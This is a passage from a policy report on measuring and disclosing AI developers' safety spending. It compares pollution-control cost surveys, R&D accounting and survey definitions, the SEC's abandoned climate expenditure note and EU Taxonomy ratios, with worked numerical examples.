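Other economists reached the opposite conclusion using a model that, in effect, compares each plant with itself in other years. Their results suggested that earlier cost estimates were too high and that reported spending may well overstate what pollution control costs a plant. When they used a model that also drew on differences between plants, every estimate was higher and closer to the earlier work. They thought these estimates were biased because the model left out some differences between plants.

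An old steel mill may have leaky furnaces, high fuel bills and high pollution control costs, all because of its age. If an economist compares it with a modern mill, pollution control will seem to have large hidden costs, but much of that extra cost comes from running an old mill. Comparing the old mill with itself across years largely avoids this problem, because it is old in every year of the data.

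That is a good reason to be suspicious of very large estimates of hidden cost, but the comparison over time has a weakness too. Streitwieser quotes a warning from Gray and Shadbegian, two economists who used the PACE data, that precise estimates are harder to get when spending differs mostly between plants and changes little within each one. Mistakes on the form then make up more of the change within a plant. Hidden costs may also be unusually large in steel, and the two findings could both be right about different plants. Either way, the PACE totals record what plants identified as pollution control, and there is no agreed factor for converting them into its true cost.

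An auditor could not settle this either, because the steel mills recorded their hidden costs in real accounts, under headings that may have been proper.

### Training that serves two purposes

Some AI safety work, like the scrubber, is separate from production. A developer might run a filter that screens a finished model's answers for instructions on making weapons, or pay outside experts to test the model before release. The developer could report the cost of either with little dispute over what to count.

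Training a model to do what its users intend is more like the boiler, because the same computing makes the model both safer and more useful. To apply the PACE rule, the developer would have to say what the model would have cost without the safety aim. If the baseline is a raw model without this training, the full cost of the training counts as safety spending. If the baseline is the cheapest model that customers would pay for, very little counts, because most of the training would have happened anyway. There is no list price for a model built without the safety aim, and as a technique becomes standard across the industry, its reported cost could drop to zero even though every developer still uses it.

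The 1992 fallback would be worse because it would let a developer count an entire training run, which might cost hundreds of millions of dollars, as safety spending based on its own account of why it did the work. A better mandate would list dedicated safety work and joint training costs separately, and require each developer to state the baseline it used for the joint costs. Readers could then rely more on the figure for dedicated work, and see when a sudden rise in joint costs came from a change of baseline.

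The PACE categories would transfer badly to AI. In 2005 the Bureau told plants to leave out research and development. It also excluded from the main totals the cost of redesigning products to pollute less when customers use them, as with low-sulphur petrol. Those exclusions make sense for a survey of factory pollution, but at a frontier AI developer much of the safety spending is research, and much of the risk arises when people use the product. A survey with the same exclusions would probably miss most of the spending that reformers want to count.

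## Research and development figures in company accounts and official surveys

Company accounts and other official surveys cover the research and development (R&D) that the PACE survey left out. Accounting standards require companies to report a yearly R&D total in their audited financial statements, which are public if the company is a registrant. Statistical agencies collect far more detail through surveys, but they keep each company's answers confidential. Neither system was designed to measure safety, and their definitions of R&D differ slightly.

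### An expense in America, sometimes an asset elsewhere

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes US accounting standards, set the US rules on accounting for R&D in 1974 with its Statement No. 2. The rules are now Topic 730 of its codified standards (ASC 730), and KPMG's *Research and development* (2025) describes them as largely unchanged since 1974. A company must record its R&D costs as expenses in the year it incurs them and disclose the total for every year that its income statement covers.

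The total covers work that aims to develop or significantly improve a product, service or process. It includes salaries, a reasonable share of overheads, and research that the company buys from contractors. If equipment has another future use, such as a chip that could later run models for customers, the company keeps it on the books as an asset and counts its depreciation as R&D while researchers use it.

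According to the handbook chapter *ASC 730 Research and Development*, the standard does not cover market research, routine alterations to existing products, R&D done for others under contract, or internally developed software, which has its own rules. An AI model is arguably software, so a developer's accountants may have to decide which rules apply to a training run before anyone can know what the R&D total includes.

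Listed companies in the European Union and many other countries follow international standards instead. The relevant one, IAS 38, also treats research as an expense, because at that stage a company cannot show that the work will ever earn anything. Development is different. According to IAS Plus' *IAS 38 — Intangible Assets*, a company capitalises development costs, meaning that it records them as an asset, once it has established that the product is technically and commercially feasible. aCOWtancy's *Research costs and development costs*, a training text for accountants, lists six things the company must demonstrate:

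- it is technically feasible to complete the asset;
- the company intends to complete it and then use or sell it;
- the company is able to use or sell it;
- it will probably bring future economic benefits;
- the company has the technical, financial and other resources to finish the job;
- the company can measure the spending reliably.

Suppose the glassworks spends $10 million in one year on inventing a heat-resistant glass, and can meet all six conditions only for the last $4 million. Under the American rules its R&D expense is $10 million. Under the international rules it is $6 million, and the other $4 million becomes an asset that the company writes off over later years. A ratio of safety spending to R&D expense would therefore be higher for a developer under the international rules than for one with the same spending under the American rules, unless the law required the ratio to use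 all R&D spending in the year, however the company books it.

Readers of company accounts may gain little from seeing development costs recorded as an asset. Bank lending officers said that information about capitalised development costs did little to help them decide on loans, according to *Recognition of development costs*, an IFRS Foundation staff paper on the simpler international standard for smaller companies.

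Expensing also has a drawback, because it gives managers an easy way to raise profit in a bad year. If the glassworks is heading for a pre-tax profit $1 million below its target, cancelling $1 million of research closes the gap. Cancelling $1 million of equipment that would have lasted ten years adds only $100,000, because the company would have spread the cost over that period. Safety research could be especially vulnerable to such cuts, since they rarely reduce sales in the same year.

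The international rules weaken this incentive for development that passes the test, but they also give managers a reason to declare a project feasible a few months early, because doing so moves its costs out of this year's expenses.

### What the total leaves out

The R&D total is one number for the whole company. A reader can see that it fell by $1 million, but not which project the managers cancelled or what the project was for. If spending on another project rose by the same amount, the reader would see no change. For an AI developer, the total also does not show how much went to researchers and how much to computing.

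The last of these gaps is about to narrow. In November 2024 FASB issued ASU 2024-03, a standard that requires public companies to add a note breaking down the expense lines in their income statements. The categories include employee compensation, depreciation, amortisation of intangible assets and inventory purchases, according to Deloitte's *FASB Issues Final Standard on Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses (DISE)*. Everything else in the line goes under "other items", as RSM's *FASB issues final guidance on disaggregated expense disclosures* explains. The standard applies to financial years that begin after 15 December 2026, and to quarterly reports a year later, according to Forvis Mazars' *Details on FASB's New Public Company Expense Disclosures*. Most companies will therefore publish their first breakdown in early 2028, in their annual reports for 2027.

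Here is how the note might look for two hypothetical AI developers that do identical research, one of which rents its computing while the other owns its data centres.

| Part of R&D expense | Developer that rents | Developer that owns |
|---|---|---|
| Employee compensation | $3.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Depreciation | $0.2 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Other items | $6.8 billion | $2.5 billion |
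| Total | $10.0 billion | $10.0 billion |

The staff figure is new and fairly useful. Spending on computing is harder to identify because companies report rent paid to a cloud provider under "other items", along with data licences, electricity and other purchases. A reader could make a decent estimate of it for a developer that owns its data centres, but a worse one for a developer that rents.

The note would not show the purpose of the spending. The salary of someone who studies how models deceive people would go on the same line as that of someone who makes models faster. If either developer moved 500 people from safety to product work at the same pay, every figure in the table would stay the same.

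The standard also does not change the existing expense lines on companies' income statements, according to Deloitte's *Frequently Asked Questions About ASU 2024-03 on Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses*. A company that spreads its R&D cost over other lines and discloses the total only in a note would have no R&D line to break down.

### Companies that patent but report no R&D

The American rule has been in force for half a century and requires only a single audited figure. Yet about half of the companies on the New York Stock Exchange report no R&D figure, not even a zero, according to *Innovation disclosure in times of uncertainty*, citing Koh and Reeb.

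Many companies that leave R&D blank in their accounts presumably do no research. Restaurant chains, for example, have little reason to. *Missing R&D* (Koh and Reeb, 2015) used patents to test whether this explains all the blanks. It found that 10.5 percent of the companies with no R&D figure had applied for and received patents, 14 times the rate among companies that reported zero R&D (less than 1 percent). The patenting companies that left R&D blank had patent filings much like those of the bottom 90 to 95 percent of companies that reported R&D.

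The two economists also looked at companies that changed auditor for reasons outside their control. Those that held patents but had left R&D blank were more likely to report some R&D spending after the change. This suggests that at least part of the spending predated the change, and that whether companies reported it depended partly on the auditor.

A later working paper, *Mismeasuring innovation around the world*, extended the comparison to 29 countries. Patenting companies that did not report R&D averaged 23.69 patents a year, against 25.73 for companies that reported it. The first average excludes companies without patents, so it shows only that some of the companies that left out the figure innovate on a large scale.

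A company may have an innocent reason for leaving its R&D figure blank. *Innovation disclosure in times of uncertainty* mentions companies that cannot separate R&D from general expenses and companies whose R&D is too small to be material. It also mentions inattention, which has few consequences when enforcement is weak. Patent records can't be used to distinguish between these explanations. They also miss companies that keep their inventions secret, so the true number of companies with unreported research could be higher than the records suggest.

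For a safety mandate, the most useful finding here is the difference between blanks and zeros. A company that reports zero makes a claim that others can hold it to, and on this evidence the claim is nearly always consistent with its patents. A blank could mean almost anything, as it could on the PACE form.

*Deleting Unreported Innovation* (Koh, Reeb and colleagues, 2022) found that dropping companies that don't report R&D spending from a study, or counting their spending as zero, can bias the results. A journalist who ranked AI developers by reported safety spending and put those that gave no figure at the bottom would be making the second mistake. Requiring every covered developer to enter a number, even if it is zero, would prevent most of these errors at almost no cost.

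### How official surveys define R&D

Statistical agencies take their definition from the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the current edition of a guide that has defined R&D for more than half a century. The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Under its manual, an activity counts as R&D only if it meets five criteria together:

- It is novel. A business must be after findings that are new to it and not already in use in its industry, so copying or reverse engineering a rival's product does not count.
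- It is creative, in that it rests on original ideas or hypotheses and goes beyond routine changes.
- It is uncertain. At the outset, nobody can say precisely what the result will be, or how much time and money it will take.
- It is systematic, which means that someone plans it, budgets for it and keeps records.
- It is transferable or reproducible. Other researchers must be able to use the results and repeat the work. Colleagues inside the same company are enough, so trade secrets can qualify, and so can experiments that fail.

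The definition includes development, but only "experimental development", which ends when the work stops meeting the criteria. The manual gives the example of a fighter bomber. Once a test aircraft has flown, the manufacturer may build as many as ten more to integrate the plane into an air defence system. Much of that work is still R&D, because engineers are combining components that nobody has combined before. The trial batch that follows is not R&D, even though the air force has yet to order the plane in quantity. The OECD acknowledges that the cut-off is hard to define and requires "engineering judgement".

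The OECD's definition of R&D excludes several activities that matter for safety. Routine tests do not count, even if R&D staff carry them out, and neither does routine compliance with inspections, standards and regulations, or after-sales service and trouble-shooting. But if a problem with a finished product leads to new research, the OECD counts that work as "feedback" R&D.

Phase 1 to 3 drug trials, which a company runs before it gets permission to manufacture a drug, count as R&D by convention. Phase 4 trials, which follow patients after approval, count only if they bring about a further scientific or technological advance.

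### Three kinds of AI safety work

Interpretability researchers study how the computations inside a model produce its answers. A project to invent a new method for this would easily meet all five criteria, even if the method failed, provided the team plans the work and writes down what it finds.

Applying the method after it has been developed may not count as R&D. Suppose the team publishes it and a rival applies it unchanged to each new model. Unless the rival is trying to learn something new, this work fails the novelty test because it uses knowledge already available in the industry. The rival would then report no R&D for the work, even if the method improves safety as much as it did for the team that developed it.

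Testing before release is harder to classify. If a developer runs the same 40 tests on every model to see whether it will help someone make a weapon, they look like routine tests by the time the model is finished, and the OECD would not count them as R&D. If the law requires the tests, the exclusion for routine compliance also applies.

But the same tests might count if the developer ran them two months earlier. The OECD counts prototype testing as R&D while engineers are still using the results to improve the design, as well as routine debugging done before experimental development ends. A developer that retrains its model after each round of tests could reasonably call all but the last round R&D. Inventing a new test would normally count too.

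The drug convention is another argument for inclusion, since phase 3 trials are also a fairly standard way to check that a product is safe before release. The OECD made that exception so that countries would produce comparable figures, but the manual's chapter on definitions has no similar exception for AI. Two developers could therefore run identical tests and defensibly classify them differently.

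Monitoring a model after release mostly falls outside the definition of R&D. A developer might run a second model continuously to scan conversations for signs of misuse, and employ people to review what it flags. This is closer to after-sales service than to research. If the reviewers discover a new way of getting around the model's safeguards and researchers then devise an original defence, the work on the defence counts as feedback R&D, but the scanning that exposed the problem still does not, even though it may well cost more.

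### The American survey

The main US survey of business R&D is the Business Enterprise Research and Development (BERD) Survey, sponsored jointly by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a federal agency, and the Census Bureau. Similar surveys go back to 1953. The 2023 sample had 46,000 companies, and the Bureau automatically includes those known to do a lot of R&D and those with very large payrolls. The biggest AI developers are therefore almost certainly in the sample, whether or not they are publicly traded.

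As with PACE, the law requires companies to reply and the Bureau keeps their answers confidential. The response rate for 2023 was 71 percent. Approved researchers can study individual answers in secure data centres, under the same duty of confidentiality. If the survey had a question about AI safety spending, these researchers could see how that spending varied with a company's size or growth, but they could not disclose what any one company spent.

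The definition of R&D in the U.S. Census Bureau's *2024 Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey* (2024) closely follows the OECD's. It excludes routine product testing and quality control "unless they are an integral part of an R&D project", so a developer may be able to count the tests it runs during training. Software development counts only if it depends on a scientific or technological advance, so adding a feature to an existing program does not count.

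Companies also report on the form what percentage of the R&D they pay for and carry out in the United States was for artificial intelligence, which the Bureau defines as the branch of computer science and engineering "devoted to making machines intelligent". A company such as Anthropic would presumably answer close to 100 percent. The form does not break AI R&D down by purpose, so safety research cannot be separated from other AI research in the survey.

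The U.S. Census Bureau's business R&D survey does have questions about the purpose of R&D in other fields. In odd-numbered years, companies report how much of their R&D has applications in energy, defence, health, agriculture and environmental protection. The 2021 form, *BRD-1 Business R&D Survey*, specified that environmental protection included pollution abatement. In its energy example, a semiconductor maker that devotes 10 percent of its domestic R&D to making its products more energy efficient reports 10 percent, although it does not sell energy products.

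A question about AI safety would fit easily into that list. Because companies may report the same research under several headings, they would not have to split the cost of a project that makes a model both safer and more useful, and could count all of it under safety. The main weakness is that the answer would then be the share of research with some safety application, which could be far higher than the share that the company would not have done without a safety purpose. A developer might honestly answer 60 percent where the counterfactual method used for PACE would give 5 percent.

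The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, recommends in its *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* that another Census survey include an item on AI expenditures. This would help economists track how much businesses invest in AI, but it would not show how much of that money goes to safety.

### Why a company's two totals differ

A listed company begins its BERD answer with the R&D total from its annual report. It then subtracts items that accountants include and the survey does not, such as customer-sponsored research, product support by R&D employees, the cost of preparing bids, phase 4 drug trials, and unfinished research acquired from another company. The result is the R&D that the company itself paid for. Further questions separate American from foreign research, and work by the company's own staff from work by contractors. A separate section covers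 research that others paid for.

Suppose an American AI developer reports R&D expense of $5 billion. Its answers might run like this:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| R&D expense in the annual report | $5.0 billion |
| Less unfinished research acquired with a start-up | –$0.4 billion |
| Less product support by research staff | –$0.1 billion |
| R&D the company paid for | $4.5 billion |
| Less R&D abroad | –$0.8 billion |
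| Less contract and collaborative research at home | –$0.5 billion |
| Plus work at home that customers paid for | +$0.2 billion |
| R&D the company performed in the United States | $3.4 billion |

The last figure is almost a third lower than the first, but both are correct because they measure different things. Investors want to know what the company spent worldwide, while government statisticians want to know how much research took place in the country. The worldwide figure makes more sense for a safety ratio, since training a model abroad doesn't make it less dangerous.

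Some of the difference between accounts and surveys comes from their definitions of R&D, and this part is harder to trace. ASC 730 covers work that significantly improves a company's own product, whereas the OECD definition also requires findings that are new to the industry. A developer that spends $200 million to match a feature its rivals already sell could properly count the money as R&D in its accounts. Most of that spending would probably not meet the OECD definition, but it isn't on the list of items to subtract, so the person filling in the form would have to remember the general definition and take it out.

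Large AI training runs raise a similar difficulty. The OECD discusses first-of-a-kind icebreakers and nuclear power stations, which a builder may use for research and ordinary service at the same time. It counts only the extra cost due to their experimental nature as R&D. If statisticians treated training runs the same way, they would count only part of the cost of a run that mostly scaled up known methods to make a commercial model. An accountant might include the cost of the whole run in the R&D total.

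Some evidence suggests that companies have struggled with the boundary. NCSES says that during the 2023 survey some companies stopped including spending that did not meet the definition, which led to a "meaningful decrease" in the R&D reported for that year. It did not revise the figures for earlier years, so the series has a break. Companies may have included the extra spending partly because they started from the accounting total, though NCSES does not say so. NCSES lists differences in how companies interpret R&D as a known source of error, but has no measure of its size.

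The survey is stricter than the accounts in one respect, because the Bureau instructs companies to report their R&D expense even if it is too small to be material to their financial statements. In 1975 the SEC's staff wanted companies to disclose environmental spending on the same basis. Unlike those disclosures, the figure a company gives the Bureau is never made public.

### Dividing safety spending by R&D

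An R&D total would make a workable denominator for a safety ratio. Large AI companies that are registrants already publish an audited figure, and it is closer to the work that creates new risks than revenue or total costs are. A drafter would need to specify whether the total includes capitalised development and acquired research. Otherwise a developer's ratio could fall because it bought a start-up, even if its safety work had not changed.

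The numerator is the harder figure to establish. No rule in ASC 730, IAS 38, ASU 2024-03 or the BERD Survey requires a company to work out how much of its R&D was for safety, so most developers may never have produced the figure in a form that an auditor could check. Limiting the numerator to safety *research* would at least make it consistent with the denominator, and the auditor could check it against the five criteria.

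But that limit would leave out a lot of spending. Suppose a developer with $10 billion of R&D spends $300 million on safety research and another $200 million on routine tests and on monitoring its released models. Its research-only ratio is 3 percent. Counting all $500 million would raise the ratio to 5 percent, but $200 million in the numerator would be missing from the denominator. A cleaner approach would be to publish the $300 million as a share of R&D and the $200 million as a separate amount, next to the cost of running the models for customers.

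A research-only figure could also fall while safety spending rises. When a team first invents a way to detect deception in a model, the spending is R&D. If the method works, the developer will want to run it on every model and every conversation. The method then becomes a routine test or a form of monitoring, and spending on it no longer counts as R&D. The developer might be spending ten times as much on the method as before while its published figure for safety research goes down.

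## Attributing expenditures to climate in audited accounts

Accounting rules don't separate safety research from other R&D, but in March 2024 the SEC adopted a rule that would have required registrants to report separately what storms, floods and fires had cost them. The total would have appeared in a note to the audited financial statements whenever it reached 1 percent of a figure specified in the rule. The 1970s rule on pollution control spending, by contrast, leaves companies to judge what is material. The 2024 rule never took effect, so it offers a detailed design but no evidence of how well the design works.

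### The weather note

The SEC's rule, *The Enhancement and Standardization of Climate-Related Disclosures for Investors* (2024), also covered greenhouse gas emissions and board oversight of climate risk. Its expenditure requirements were in a new Article 14 of Regulation S-X. Free Writings' *Regulation S-X Disclosure Requirements* (2024) reprints the text, which applies to costs from "severe weather events and other natural conditions". The examples are hurricanes, tornadoes, flooding, drought, wildfires, extreme temperatures and sea level rise. A company would have counted what it spent on repairing or replacing damaged property and on restarting or moving its operations, as well as any fall in the book value of damaged assets.

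These costs went into two separate totals, each with its own threshold:

- Expenses and losses in the income statement. The company had to report them if they came to at least 1 percent of its profit or loss before tax, unless they were below $100,000.
- Capitalised costs and charges on the balance sheet. The company had to report them if they came to at least 1 percent of shareholders' equity (its assets minus its debts), unless they were below $500,000.

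Both tests used absolute values, so a loss of $50 million set the same threshold as a profit of $50 million. Companies could not subtract insurance payouts from either total. If they reported a total, they had to list the payouts separately.

Suppose a tornado hits the glassworks in a year when it earns $50 million before tax and has equity of $400 million. The glassworks spends $700,000 on clean-up and small repairs, which it records as expenses, and $3 million on a new roof, which it capitalises. Its insurer pays $600,000 towards the clean-up.

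| | Cost of the tornado | Threshold | Must it report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expenses and losses | $700,000 | $500,000 (1 percent of pre-tax profit) | Yes |
| Capitalised costs | $3 million | $4 million (1 percent of equity) | No |

The company therefore has to publish the smaller cost, which its insurer mostly covered, and can leave out the cost of the roof. According to *SEC’s Final Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2024), the SEC accepted that this could give readers an incomplete picture, and pointed out that companies were free to report both totals. Grannis, Lopez and colleagues, the Cleary Gottlieb lawyers who wrote the paper, doubt that many companies would have reported both.

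The threshold also changes with profit, which can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the tornado. If the same tornado came in a year when the glassworks earned $90 million, the threshold would be $900,000 and the company would not report the $700,000 clean-up. But if it had also paid $25 million that year to settle an unrelated lawsuit, its profit would drop to $65 million and the threshold to $650,000, so it would have to report the clean-up. The date of the tornado matters too, because in the original $50 million year, a tornado in December might leave $400,000 of the clean-up in one year and $300,000 in the next, and neither amount would reach $500,000.

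Because the totals covered every event in the year, a company could not safely ignore a small one. A $200,000 flood in February might become reportable only after a fire in November added to the total. Grannis and colleagues advised companies to track all such costs from the start.

### When has a storm caused a cost?

The SEC required companies to decide only whether a storm had caused a cost, not whether climate change had caused the storm. This avoided a difficult scientific question, but the total would not measure the cost of climate change. A footnote in the SEC's explanation suggested that even costs from earthquakes might count.

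A company had to attribute the entire cost to an event if the event was a "significant contributing factor" in that cost, and none of it otherwise. In the SEC's example, a tornado damages a factory roof, and the owner reports the full cost of the repair even if other factors contributed to the roof's condition.

The Census Bureau's main method for PACE was to subtract what a plant would have spent anyway. If the glassworks had already planned to replace its old roof in two years, someone using this method would have to estimate how much of the $3 million was due to the tornado and how much to age. Article 14 requires no such estimate, but the whole amount then depends on a yes-or-no judgement about whether the tornado was a significant factor. If two companies with identical roofs judge this differently, one will count $3 million and the other nothing.

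It is harder to judge whether weather caused an expense when the damage happens somewhere else. Grannis and colleagues describe a company that has to buy parts elsewhere at double the price because its supplier failed to deliver them. The company would probably have to ask the supplier whether bad weather was a significant reason for the failure. If it was, the company would count the whole price of the replacement parts, even if the original supplier had refunded its money or never charged it.

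The SEC treated carbon offsets, which are credits a company buys to claim emission cuts made elsewhere, differently from storm damage. If offsets or renewable energy certificates were a material part of a company's plan to meet a climate target it had published, it had to report how much it had spent on them, any losses on those it held as assets, and their value at the start and end of the year. No percentage or minimum amount applied. The amount spent on offsets is easy to establish because a company buys them separately and for one purpose, whereas the amount for storm damage is uncertain. But the decision to report offsets depended on the company's view of what was material, while for storm damage it was a matter of arithmetic.

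### What left the audited note

The SEC's original proposal, of March 2022, would have put much more into the audited accounts. It covered the weather and "transition activities", the steps a company takes to reduce its emissions. Companies would have reported what they spent and how each line of their accounts had changed as a result.

| | Proposal, 2022 | Final rule, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of weather and transition on each line of the accounts | Audited note | Dropped |
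| Costs that result from severe weather | Audited note | Audited note |
| Spending on lower emissions and on reducing climate risks | Audited note | Description under Regulation S-K, if material |
| Base for the 1 percent test of spending | Total expensed or total capitalised spending | Pre-tax profit or loss, or equity |
| Earlier years | Included from the first report | Only years for which the company already had to report |

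The proposal drew much opposition. The SEC received more than 24,000 comment letters on the whole rule, according to Davis Polk's *Amid storm of controversy, SEC adopts final climate disclosure rules*. Bloomberg Tax reported that companies, auditors and some investors criticised the 1 percent trigger for individual lines of the accounts, which opponents called unworkable.

Under the final rule, a company would have had to describe and quantify its material expenditures on reducing or adapting to climate risks, on any transition plan it had disclosed, and on its published targets. But management would have decided which expenditures were material, and the auditor's opinion would not have covered these disclosures. Companies would also have had an extra year to prepare them.

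The spending that the SEC moved out of the note is more relevant to a safety mandate than the costs that remained, because companies choose to spend that money to make harm less likely. The remaining costs came mostly from harm that had already happened. If the glassworks had reinforced its roof before the tornado, that spending would probably have appeared in the unaudited description, or nowhere if management thought it immaterial. The audited notes could therefore have shown costs for a company that had not prepared and nothing for one that had.

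Storm damage is also easier to audit, because an auditor can use a tornado's date to match repair bills to it. Spending to lower emissions often has the same joint-cost problem as the glassworks' furnace.

### Objections and replies

Many commenters wanted companies to report only material amounts, or at least wanted a threshold of 5 or 10 percent. The SEC replied that a 1 percent threshold was clearer to apply, made underreporting less likely and made reports easier to compare. U.S. Steel's five years of omissions under a materiality rule support the point about underreporting.

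Uyeda (2024), one of the two commissioners who voted against the rule, objected that the SEC singled out climate. He said climate was the only context in which a company had to explain expenses above 1 percent of pre-tax income and analyse what had contributed to them. This is a fair description of the rule, and an AI safety note would attract the same complaint.

Using profit as the base is harder to defend. The SEC said investors know the figure well and companies can easily calculate it. But in its 2020 rules on acquired businesses, it had already added revenue to a test that used income alone, because the income test could lead companies with near-zero profits to disclose immaterial information.

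The SEC conceded that companies would have to use judgement and might reach different conclusions about the same storm, but it preferred this to a more prescriptive rule. It also required each company to explain how it arrived at its figures, including its main assumptions and judgements. These explanations would help a careful reader adjust the figures, but would not help someone who ranks companies by the totals.

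Auditors would have had to review those judgements, and each company's internal financial controls would have had to cover them. The SEC reduced the work by narrowing the note and dropping the earlier years, but it did not give companies an extra year to comply with it. The SEC estimated that the whole rule would cost larger registrants just over $1 million in the first year and other registrants $862,000, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Adopts Climate Change Disclosure Rules for Public Companies*.

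Counting the full cost before insurance also overstates what a storm costs a company. The SEC addressed this with a separate line for insurance and other recoveries. Double counting was less of a danger within the note, since a roof damaged by two storms would enter a single total once. It would become a problem if regulators wrote similar rules for other risks. A company that replaced a roof because of both a storm and a fire-safety order could report the full $3 million under each rule, and a reader who added the two would get $6 million.

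### The SEC abandons its rule

The commissioners had approved the rule by 3 votes to 2, and opponents sued almost immediately. A lottery sent the cases to the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court. On 4 April 2024 the SEC suspended the rule until the court finished its review, but said it would defend the rule vigorously.

After the change of administration, the SEC voted on 27 March 2025 to stop defending the rule. In July it told the court that it did not intend to reconsider the rule at that time, and asked the judges to decide the case. On 12 September 2025 the court instead put the case on hold until the SEC either reconsidered the rule through the formal process, with public comment, or defended it again. The judges said the SEC was responsible for deciding what happened to its own rule, and they have not ruled on whether it was lawful.

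On 29 May 2026 the SEC proposed to withdraw its entire climate disclosure rule. The SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026, 91 FR 33296) argues mainly that the agency never had the authority to adopt the rule. On this view, Congress limited mandatory disclosure to matters central to a company's business and finances, and did not clearly authorise a rule of such political importance. The SEC now also treats its caution about environmental disclosure in the 1970s as evidence that it lacked this authority, although the appeals court that upheld its refusal to require more disclosure in 1979 did not say so.

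The SEC's other reasons concern policy. It argues that existing rules already require companies to disclose material climate information, that the 2024 rule went beyond the purposes of securities law, and that it would discourage companies from going public. The SEC also says the rule's costs outweigh its benefits, and estimates that withdrawal would save registrants about $4.9 billion a year over ten years, according to Venable's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026). That figure covers the whole rule, including emissions reports, so it is a poor guide to the cost of an expenditure note alone. The environmental law group Earthjustice called the proposed withdrawal arbitrary and capricious, the same charge that the NRDC brought against the SEC in the 1970s.

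The SEC had not finalized its withdrawal of the climate rules by 31 August 2026, when it told the court that it was still reviewing more than 19,000 comments, according to Mondaq's *Rescinded, Required, Pending* (2026). Venable thought a final decision was unlikely before late 2026 or early 2027. In late November, A&O Shearman still expected several other disclosure reforms to be finalized in early 2027 (*The SEC's Public Company Agenda*, 2026), so the withdrawal is probably pending too.

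SEC chairman Paul Atkins has shown no sign of changing course. He told executives in Atlanta that the rule would have doubled the length of the average annual report with immaterial information, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *What Trump’s sheriff of Wall Street said in his address to top Atlanta execs* (2026). No company ever had to comply with the rule, so nobody can check that claim against real filings or know whether investors would have used the weather note.

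### A threshold for safety spending

A threshold set by rule would stop an AI developer from deciding that its safety budget was too small to mention. But a threshold of 1 percent of total spending would exempt the larger of the two developers that each spend $300 million on safety, since its threshold would be $600 million, and it would not have to argue that its safety budget was immaterial. Pre-tax profit would be a worse base, since a young company can lose billions one year and break even the next. A fixed sum of, say, $10 million would cover both developers every year.

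Whatever the threshold, a developer would have to decide which costs to include in the figure. Article 14's approach would work fairly well for the cost of responding to an incident. If a model leaked customers' data, the developer could trace the costs of the investigation, repairs and compensation to a particular day. Most safety work can't be traced this way. For training that makes a model both safer and more useful, the developer would report the full cost if safety was a "significant contributing factor" and nothing otherwise, much as under the 1992 fallback in PACE. The developer could reasonably argue for either, and an auditor would have little basis for overruling it.

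## EU Taxonomy ratios: the share of spending that meets a standard

Under the SEC's weather rule, a company would have decided for itself whether a storm was a significant cause of a cost. The EU Taxonomy is a classification of economic activities, with technical criteria for each. Companies report what share of their money is tied to activities that meet the criteria, regardless of causes or motives. The European Commission, the EU's executive, lists the activities and sets the criteria under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2020/852* (2020). The European Commission (2021) wanted the Taxonomy to steer capital towards sustainable investment and make the market more transparent.

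Article 8 of the Regulation requires the companies it covers to publish each year the shares of their turnover, capital expenditure and operating expenditure that are tied to qualifying activities. These ratios appear alongside other sustainability information, including the company's effects on society. Article 8 sets no minimum for the ratios, unlike the American rules that make health insurers spend at least a set share of premiums on care.

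### Eligible and aligned activities

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/2178* (2021) defines the ratios. An activity is *eligible* if the Commission's lists describe it, whether or not the company carries it out cleanly. It is *aligned* if it also passes these tests:

- It contributes substantially to at least one of six environmental objectives. These are limiting climate change, adapting to it, protecting water and marine resources, moving to a circular economy, preventing pollution, and protecting biodiversity.
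- It does no significant harm to any of the others.
- The company meets minimum safeguards, which concern human rights and labour standards.

The Commission's technical criteria spell out the first two tests. For example, a company must check whether floods, heat or other climate hazards threaten the activity. Mondaq's *EU Taxonomy Overhaul* describes a March 2026 draft that arranged this check in four steps: screen for hazards, assess any serious ones, write an adaptation plan, and carry it out. A new plant would have to carry out its plan before it starts operating.

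An activity that fails even one criterion is not aligned. An activity missing from the lists can't be aligned either, so a company in an unlisted line of business reports zero alignment, no matter how clean it is.

### A worked example

Suppose a manufacturer invests €500 million in a year.

| Investment | Amount | Eligible | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat pump factory that passes every test | €80 million | €80 million | €80 million |
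| Battery factory that cannot document one of its chemicals | €120 million | €120 million | Nothing |
| Activities that the lists do not describe | €300 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| Total | €500 million | €200 million | €80 million |

The company's eligible share is 40 percent and its aligned share is 16 percent. The 24-point difference is spending on activities that could have qualified but failed a test, in this case because of the records for one chemical.

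The Taxonomy counts the full cost of the heat pump factory, while the PACE method would have counted only the extra cost over a more polluting factory. The Taxonomy therefore avoids having to estimate the extra cost, but its ratio measures only the share of a company's spending that goes into qualifying business. A company that makes only heat pumps could report 100 percent without having spent anything extra on the environment.

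Joint costs still arise when one plant serves both an aligned activity and another activity. The company must split the cost on a basis that suits the production process, and explain that basis. It may count each euro only once, even if the activity serves several objectives.

The denominator includes assets that a company acquires by buying another business. If the manufacturer also bought a rival with €300 million of ineligible assets, its aligned share would drop from 16 to 10 percent, even though its own factories had not changed.

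### Credit for a plan

A company can count some spending before the activity passes the tests if it has a "CapEx plan" to expand an aligned activity, or to bring an eligible one up to standard within five years. Its management body must approve the plan, directly or by delegation, and the company must publish the plan's aims, timing and expected total cost. The plan can run longer than five years, up to ten, only if the company can justify this by the nature of the activity and the upgrade.

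If the company spent €50 million of the money for the battery factory on equipment to replace the undocumented chemical under such a plan, the numerator would rise to €130 million and the ratio to 26 percent. The factory's sales would not count toward the aligned share of turnover until the factory met the standard.

This arrangement rewards a company for starting the work, but it could also reward empty promises. To address this, the Commission requires a company to correct the ratios it has already published if its plan stops meeting the conditions. The manufacturer would then have to change its 26 percent back to 16. If the Commission changes the criteria before the plan is complete, the company must either update the plan within two years, which restarts the five-year period, or restate its ratios. None of the American rules in earlier sections gave credit for planned improvements and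 then withdrew it when the improvements did not happen.

### A narrow kind of operating expenditure

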